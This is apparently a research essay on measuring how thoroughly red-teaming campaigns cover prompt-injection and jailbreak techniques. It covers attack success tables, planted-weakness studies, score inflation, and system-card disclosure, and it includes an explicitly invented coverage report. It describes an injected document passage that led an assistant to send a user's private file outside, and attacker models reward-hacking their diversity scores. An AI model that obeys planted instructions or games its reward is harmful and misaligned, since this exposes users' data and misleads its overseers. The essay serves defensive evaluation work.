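The most direct evidence from language models is the experiment in which Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases to combine three properties that benchmarks seldom test together. None of the original attacks succeeded against any of the six agents they tried. The rewritten attacks succeeded against all six:

| Agent | How it resists injections | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
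|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | no added defence | 7 of 40 |
| Luna with CaMeL | separates planning from untrusted data | 1 of 40 |
| Luna with MELON | reruns the agent with the user's task hidden | 8 of 40 |
| Luna with a DeBERTa detector | a small classifier flags injections | 3 of 40 |
| Luna with PromptArmor | a language model removes injections | 3 of 40 |
| Meta SecAlign-70B | a different model, trained to resist injections | 7 of 40 |

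The rewritten cases also showed differences between defences that the original cases did not. The DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor let through the same number of attacks, but the agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the detector. CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks with it.

Whether the three properties caused the failures is less certain. The result for SecAlign suggests that the choice of Luna, which had resisted every original attack, is not the whole explanation. But AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, and models may resist them because they are familiar. As a control, the same generator could rewrite the 40 cases without adding any of the three properties. If those rewrites also succeeded about seven times, novelty rather than filling the gap would explain the result.

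All 40 rewritten cases also fill the same gap, so the experiment compares only one new combination with a set of old ones. It does not show that a campaign finds more failures as its coverage rises from 60% to 90%.

### Narrow and varied attacks as training data

Developers often train the next version of a model on the attacks that broke the last one, so a campaign's coverage may also affect how robust that next version is. In support of this, Damianakis and Psounis found that training on a narrow set of attacks raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

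The result comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a standard set of fixed attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer is an attacker model that Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained by reinforcement learning. Its attacks clustered on two templates. The full results are less alarming than the single figure:

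| Attack on Qwen3-4B | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| One unseen family, based on InjecAgent | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Unseen fixed attacks, on average | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| An adaptive attacker that evolves its prompts | 57.5% | 40.0% |

On average, the narrow training made the model more resistant to attacks it had not seen, and only one attack family is known to have become more successful. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed when it was not under attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%. The experiment had no comparison model trained on equally many but more varied attacks, so it can't show that narrow training made the one family more successful.

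He, Wang and colleagues then tested variety more directly by rewarding the attacker for new strategies. A language model first describes the strategy behind each successful injection, and a second program turns the description into a vector. The method then learns a dictionary of recurring strategies from these vectors. For a new injection with vector $x$, it solves

$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Vz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

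The columns of $V$ are the known strategies and $z$ holds their weights. The $\lambda$ term keeps most of the weights at zero, so a few strategies have to account for the injection. A judge rates how fully they explain it, and the attacker gets a higher reward for an injection that the known strategies explain poorly.

They ran the attacker with and without this reward and divided each run into five phases. The attacks from each phase trained a fresh copy of the defending model, which then faced an unseen family of attacks called ChatInject:

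| Run | How well known strategies explain the attacks (first to last phase) | ChatInject success after training (first to last phase) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reward | 0.797 to 0.860 | 20% to 25% |
| With the reward | 0.777 to 0.659 | 50% to 20% |

The trend within each run is consistent with variety helping. But the first phases of the two runs produced about equally familiar attacks, and the resulting defenders failed 20% and 50% of the time. Something other than variety caused that difference of 30 percentage points. The final phases differ by only five points, so the comparison is weak evidence for the reward.

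A comparison at a fixed training size would be more convincing. According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for jailbreaks and found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the training attacks covered more skills. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a warning from Anthropic's experience with early versions of Claude Opus 5.5, which were trained to recognise injections in tool output but became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

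The variety of attacks matters, but so does how the model is taught to respond. When He, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to reason about whether each action served the user's task, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. This large improvement came without a change in the range of attacks.

These training experiments measure the robustness of the next model. None of them compares how many weaknesses campaigns with different rule coverage find in the same model. The AutoPI comparison cannot show this either, because its coverage counts only successful techniques. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks.

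### Planting known weaknesses

Nobody knows how many weaknesses a real model has, so it is hard to say what share a campaign has found. Researchers who compare tools for property-based testing avoid this problem by planting the bugs themselves. Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a platform for this in *Etna*. They chose not to measure generators by code coverage because higher coverage does not always lead to more bugs found.

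Etna contains small programs, such as a search tree, and properties they should satisfy. People write the bugs by hand and check that each one violates some property. In one example, the code that inserts a key into a tree does not check whether the key is already there. Etna switches on one bug at a time and runs each generator ten times, for up to 60 seconds each time. A generator gets credit only for bugs it finds in all ten runs.

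Researchers could run a similar check on a language model:

1. Make several copies of an open model and fine-tune each so that one technique, or one pair of techniques, sometimes makes it reveal a harmless code word.
2. Confirm that the planted technique works at the intended rate and that other prompts do not reveal the code word.
3. Give the copies to testers who do not know what the researchers planted.
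4. Have the testers run campaigns with different rule coverage but the same number of valid trials.
5. Count a weakness as found if a prompt reveals the code word on the altered copy and not on the original model.

Step 4 follows Inozemtseva and Holmes. To follow Chen and colleagues as well, the researchers could have one tool choose prompts that each cover a new rule and another choose prompts at random, then compare the weaknesses each tool finds as the budget grows.

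Simple arithmetic suggests that the answer will depend on how often each weakness appears. Suppose there are 34 techniques and the researchers plant weaknesses in ten of them at random. A broad campaign gives each technique 30 trials. A narrow one picks ten techniques at random and gives each 102 trials, so both use 1,020 trials in all. If the trials are independent, the campaigns will find this many weaknesses on average:

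| How often the technique works on a weak copy | Broad campaign (100% coverage) | Narrow campaign (29% coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 trials | 9.6 of 10 | 2.9 of 10 |
| 1 in 100 trials | 2.6 of 10 | 1.9 of 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 trials | 0.3 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |

If weaknesses appear often, 30 trials nearly always find them, and the narrow campaign wastes most of its extra trials. If they are very rare, each trial has about the same small chance of success whichever technique it uses, so only the total number of trials matters. With a fixed number of trials, coverage therefore predicts the number of failures found well for weak models but poorly for very robust ones. A planted-weakness study should include weaknesses that appear at several different rates, because testing only easy ones would overstate how well coverage predicts failures.

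Difficulty was also a problem in the software study. Qin and colleagues replaced the standard set of faults for five of their programs because those faults were too easy to detect, with an average detection rate of 60%.

The researchers should also plant some weaknesses to techniques that are not on the testers' list. If campaigns with high coverage find more of the weaknesses to listed techniques but no more of the others, the score measures thoroughness only within the list.

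Planted weaknesses may still differ from natural ones. A mutant changes one line of a program, whereas fine-tuning changes many of a model's weights and can affect its behaviour in unplanned ways. A planted weakness may have sharper boundaries than one left over from ordinary safety training, which would make it easier to find or label. Researchers could test whether the tools that find the most planted weaknesses also find the most natural ones in the unaltered model.

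### How testers and attackers can inflate the score

Even if higher coverage did lead to more failures found, it might stop doing so once people had a reason to raise the score. The easiest way to raise it is to redraw the list of rules. Suppose a campaign has tested 8 of 10 rules, or 80%. If the testers split one tested rule into five narrower ones, and their existing prompts include enough of each, the score rises to 12 of 14, or 86%, without any new prompts.

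In general, splitting one tested rule into $m$ parts changes a score of $c/K$ to

$$\frac{c + m - 1}{K + m - 1}$$

which is higher whenever $c$ is less than $K$, and approaches 100% as $m$ grows. With $m = 50$, the same campaign would score 97%. Merging the two untested rules into one gives 8 of 9, or 89%, and so does declaring one of them impossible. None of this has to be dishonest. Testers know most about the techniques they have used, and it is natural for them to draw finer distinctions there.

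One remedy is to give each original rule a fixed weight. If the five new rules share the weight of the old one, each counts for a fifth of a rule and the campaign still scores 8 out of 10.

An attacker model can also inflate its diversity score if its training rewards a high one, which is a form of reward hacking. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* reports that attacker models tend to do this. As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, the attackers change capital letters and add irrelevant prefixes, which raises scores based on wording or vector distance but leaves the underlying attack the same.

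Damianakis and Psounis argue that coverage of named techniques is harder to exploit, because changing a prompt's capitalization does not add a technique. This is probably right for surface edits. But an attacker trained directly on technique labels could learn to add phrases that cause the labelling model to assign a new label, even if the phrases don't help the attack. A strategy dictionary has the same weakness, since it also relies on a language model's description of each attack. The labelling model used for the final score should therefore differ from any the attacker trained against.

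### Frozen, independent and withheld rules

Testers can prevent most of the redrawing by freezing the list, the required number of trials and the reasons for excluding any rule before the campaign starts. If they discover a new technique during the campaign, they can add it to the next version of the list and report the score on both versions. Freezing the list doesn't help if the people who wrote it already knew which rules would be easy to cover, for example from a pilot campaign.

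It is better if someone outside the campaign writes the list of rules. An outsider has less reason to split the rules that a particular tool handles well, and several teams can use the same list. Chang and colleagues want benchmark designers to state which categories and combinations they test and which they left out on purpose. An outside list lets readers who did not design the campaign see those omissions.

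Neither measure stops a developer from training a model on the published list until it resists every attack there. To detect this, an outside group can withhold some rules and test the model with them after the main campaign. If the listed rules cause failures in 1% of trials and the withheld rules cause failures in 10%, on requests of similar difficulty, the low failure rate on the list does not extend to other attacks. He, Wang and colleagues noticed the rise from 25.7% to 30.7% only because they had kept that family of attacks out of the training data.

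Withheld rules lose their value once the developer has seen them, so the group needs a steady supply of new ones. A small set also gives imprecise results. If the group withholds five rules and none of them breaks the model, up to 45% of the techniques it might have chosen could still work, at 95% confidence ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$), even if its trials detect every rule that works.

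## Writing the coverage report: a worked example

After a campaign, the developer has a detailed log and must decide how much of it to publish. Frontier developers already report a good deal of red teaming in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but they mostly organise the results by type of harm, product or number of attempts, which makes rule coverage hard to work out.

### What developers disclose

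Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It also reports a test of prompt injection against coding agents, in which an attacker from the security company Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. With an extra safeguard that inspects tool output, the figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios.

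Anthropic also reports outside testers' attempts to break the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts. Anthropic does not divide any of these results by attack technique, so a reader cannot tell how widely the testers spread their effort. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the next version's card, from November 2026, which keeps the same main sections.

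OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives refusal rates for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which is similar to testing with withheld rules. For longer conversations, OpenAI reports how often the model resists all of $n$ attempts, which shows the effect of a larger attack budget. Elsewhere, OpenAI sums up Astra's resistance to cyber jailbreaks with a single refusal rate, 91.5% on its own tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

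Both companies also used Gray Swan's benchmark of about 1,800 prompt-injection attacks. The estimated chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra. The sets of attacks and the safeguards differed slightly, but comparing these rates is much fairer than comparing rates from private tests.

Google has disclosed less in the past. VentureBeat found that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates. For Gemini 4, Damianakis and Psounis report that Google rewards its automated attacker for finding new manipulation techniques instead of new wordings. That should broaden the search, but they point out that frontier developers use strategy lists that are unpublished or partly specific to one target. Readers therefore can't compare coverage between developers.

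Regulation has not obviously changed this. Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic says the framework contains protocols for assessing and reducing serious risks, and mentions no duty to publish a list of techniques, the number of trials per technique or a coverage figure.

### An invented report

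A coverage report needs the same details that Chouldechova and colleagues require for an attack success rate: the definition of success, the harmful requests, the attacker's resources and how several attempts combine into one result. It also needs a list of the generator rules and the number of valid trials for each.

The report below is invented. A team has tested Model X, an assistant that reads documents and uses tools, with the earlier design of 12 techniques, 8 harm areas and 3 delivery modes. Two of the techniques disguise a harmful action as a routine step in a task, so they don't apply to three harm areas where the harm is purely text. This makes six of the 96 pairs of technique and harm area infeasible and leaves 90 rows. Each technique still appears with all three delivery modes, and so does each harm area. At 30 runs per row, the campaign takes 2,700 runs.

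| Item | What the team reports (invented) | What a reader may conclude | What a reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | Version 3, frozen on 2 November 2026 | Another team could test the same rules | The list contains every attack that works |
| Target and safeguards | Model X, build 41, with its normal filters, which blocked 640 valid prompts before the model saw them | How well the whole system resisted | How the model alone would have answered those 640 prompts |
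| Effort | 2,700 different prompts, one run each, and 160 hours of staff time; the generator never saw the replies | What this amount of fixed testing found | How the system would resist an attacker who adapts |
| Infeasible rules | 6 of 96 pairs, with reasons | Why the team divides by 90 | The pairs will stay impossible if Model X gains new tools |
| Valid trials | 2,610 of 2,700 (97%) | Nearly all the prompts applied the intended technique and kept the request | The labellers made no mistakes |
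| Tested pairs | 81 of 90 (90%) had 30 valid trials | The team tried most of the listed pairs as often as planned | The system resists 90% of attacks |
| Untested pairs | The other 9, by name, with 20 valid trials each | Where to test next | These pairs are safe |
| Broken rules | 5 of 12 techniques and 17 of 90 pairs | Each of these has at least one confirmed weakness | The other seven techniques never work |
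| Failures | 54 (2.1% of valid trials) | The average rate for this mix of prompts | The rate that ordinary users or real attackers would see |
| Judge error | The judge flagged 83 responses and people confirmed 54; people also read 300 unflagged responses and found no failures | The 54 failures are very likely real | The judge missed nothing |
| Random arm | 1,000 further prompts showed nine types of failure, four of them once each | The next prompt from this generator has about a 0.4% chance of showing a new type | The chance is the same for another attacker |
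| Withheld details | The names of two techniques and all working prompts; an outside auditor has both | The totals include the withheld techniques | Readers can check those results themselves |

The 90% is a share of pairs. Each row used only one delivery mode, so the team ran 30 valid trials each on 81 of the 270 feasible combinations (30%) of technique, harm area and delivery mode. A reader who saw only "90% coverage" would probably assume the testing was much more thorough.

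The nine pairs that are not fully tested belong to two techniques that recast the request as fiction. The generator often dropped the request while rewriting it, which left too few valid trials. If a pair had no failures in its 20 valid trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 13.9%, compared with 9.5% for a pair with no failures in 30. One of the nine did have a failure, so it counts as broken even though its testing is incomplete.

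The report should also give the results for each technique:

| Technique | Valid trials | Failures | Failure rate | Harm areas with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 25 | 10.4% | 6 of 8 |
| B | 240 | 14 | 5.8% | 5 of 8 |
| C | 240 | 8 | 3.3% | 3 of 8 |
| D | 240 | 6 | 2.5% | 2 of 8 |
| E | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 of 8 |
| The other seven | 1,450 | 0 | 0% | none |

Developers can act on the results for each technique much more easily than on the totals. Technique A accounts for nearly half of the failures and works in most harm areas, so it probably needs a general fix, while technique D may need only a narrow one. For the seven techniques that produced no failures, the upper bounds on the failure rate range from 2.3% to 3.6%, after correcting for testing 12 techniques. Those bounds assume independent trials and a judge that catches every failure.

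The second assumption is doubtful here. Finding no failures in 300 unflagged responses is consistent with a miss rate of up to 1%. The campaign had 2,527 unflagged valid responses, so the judge may have missed as many as 25 failures. That would raise the total from 54 to 79 and the failure rate from 2.1% to 3.0%. Some of the missed failures could also belong to techniques that appear to have none.

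### Why the target and the attacker need exact descriptions

The details of the target and the attacker can change what a result means. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% success rate is therefore very weak evidence about the new model. It also doesn't show what ordinary users would face, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, advantages that Anthropic says real attackers typically lack. The figure also leaves out the effect of the safeguard that inspects tool output.

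The same test shows how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. If a report gave the number of attempts but didn't identify the attacker, the two success rates would look like contradictory measurements of one system.

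A run's settings can differ from its label without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some runs in earlier system cards, labelled as having the model's "thinking" turned off, actually had it on because a default had changed. Anthropic explains the mistake in the new card. The team testing Model X should save the settings each run actually used, not only the ones it meant to use.

### Withholding details without changing the totals

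A developer may have good reasons not to publish a technique that still works, but it should still include the technique in its totals. Suppose the team withholds the names of techniques A and E. If it also removed them from the figures, the number of techniques that still work would fall from 5 of 12 to 3 of 10, and the failure rate would fall from 2.1% to 1.3%. The system would look safer only because the team had left out its most common weakness and its most serious one.

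The public report can call the two techniques "technique A" and "technique E" and still give their trial and failure counts. The team can also publish a hash of the full rule list, which is a short code calculated from its exact text. If the team releases the list later, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the list hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the rules were well chosen or that the labels were right, so an outside auditor still needs access to the prompts and responses.

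### The same campaign as one number

The team could have reported only that it "tested Model X with 2,700 adversarial prompts". This is true, but it would be equally true if every prompt had used the same technique. The count also includes the 90 prompts that were not valid trials, and it doesn't show whether the system failed. The figures for Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs have some of the same limits, although Anthropic describes the outcomes.

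Alternatively, the team could have reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.1%. That at least includes the outcome, but it hides large differences between rules. In one harm area, technique A made the system fail in 10 of 30 trials, or 33%. The rate also doesn't show that the team didn't finish testing nine pairs or that the filters stopped 640 prompts.

The rate also depends on the unit. In the same log, the rate is 2.1% by valid trial, 19% by pair (17 of 90) and 42% by technique (5 of 12). A developer could report the lowest figure and a critic the highest without either saying anything false.

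### The case for single prompts

Some red teamers would object that these percentages distract from the failures. As Chouldechova and colleagues note, people traditionally used red teaming to learn what kinds of weakness a system had, not to measure a rate. A prompt that causes a failure shows developers what went wrong, and they can rerun it after a fix. An outsider can also check it without accepting the team's list of rules.

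The invented campaign has a failure of this kind. Technique E worked only once in 200 valid trials, the lowest rate of the five broken techniques. But in that one trial, a passage planted in a document led the assistant to send a user's private file to an outside address. The team reran the same prompt in 20 new sessions, which are not counted in the 2,700 runs, and it worked in nine of them. The technique worked in 0.5% of trials, but an attacker with this prompt could expect it to work roughly half the time. The team should fix the weakness before release, whatever the rest of the table looks like.

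A low average attack success rate can matter little, as it did for Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, automated attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards had succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. More than 1,000 hours of red teaming had produced only a handful of successful jailbreaks. Yet Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on the model.

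After that incident, Anthropic said that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and Quartz (2026) reports that it is working on a shared rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. IT Brief New Zealand describes the proposed scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond what they could already do?
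- How many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- How much human effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

These questions are a useful addition to the report because none of the coverage figures measures severity. The scale is for cybersecurity, so a team would have to adapt it for other harms. The second question is also about coverage, because testers have to try the same technique on many tasks to answer it, as the invented team did when it found that technique A worked in six of eight harm areas.

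Judging severity also requires someone to read the transcripts. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was the discovery and repair of a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model. The campaign could therefore have 11 failures, ten, four or none, depending on the definition of failure. Publishing short accounts of the cases, as Anthropic did, lets readers judge for themselves.

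Developers can block one prompt without fixing the weakness behind it, so they need to test many variants of the technique after a repair. Anthropic again used a rate as evidence that it had fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak. Its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Publishing a working prompt can also help attackers, so the team may have to limit reproduction to the developer and trusted testers.

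The report should record each serious failure separately, listing the technique, harm area, delivery mode, exact target, result of repeated runs, severity, and whether a fix stopped new variants as well as the original prompt. The auditor can keep the text of the working prompt instead of including it in the report.

Such records are no help when a campaign finds nothing serious, because there is no prompt for an outsider to rerun. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains the same statement. How reassuring the statement is depends on which techniques the testers tried, how often they tried them and whether their judge would have recognised a success, so readers need the coverage figures most in cases like these.
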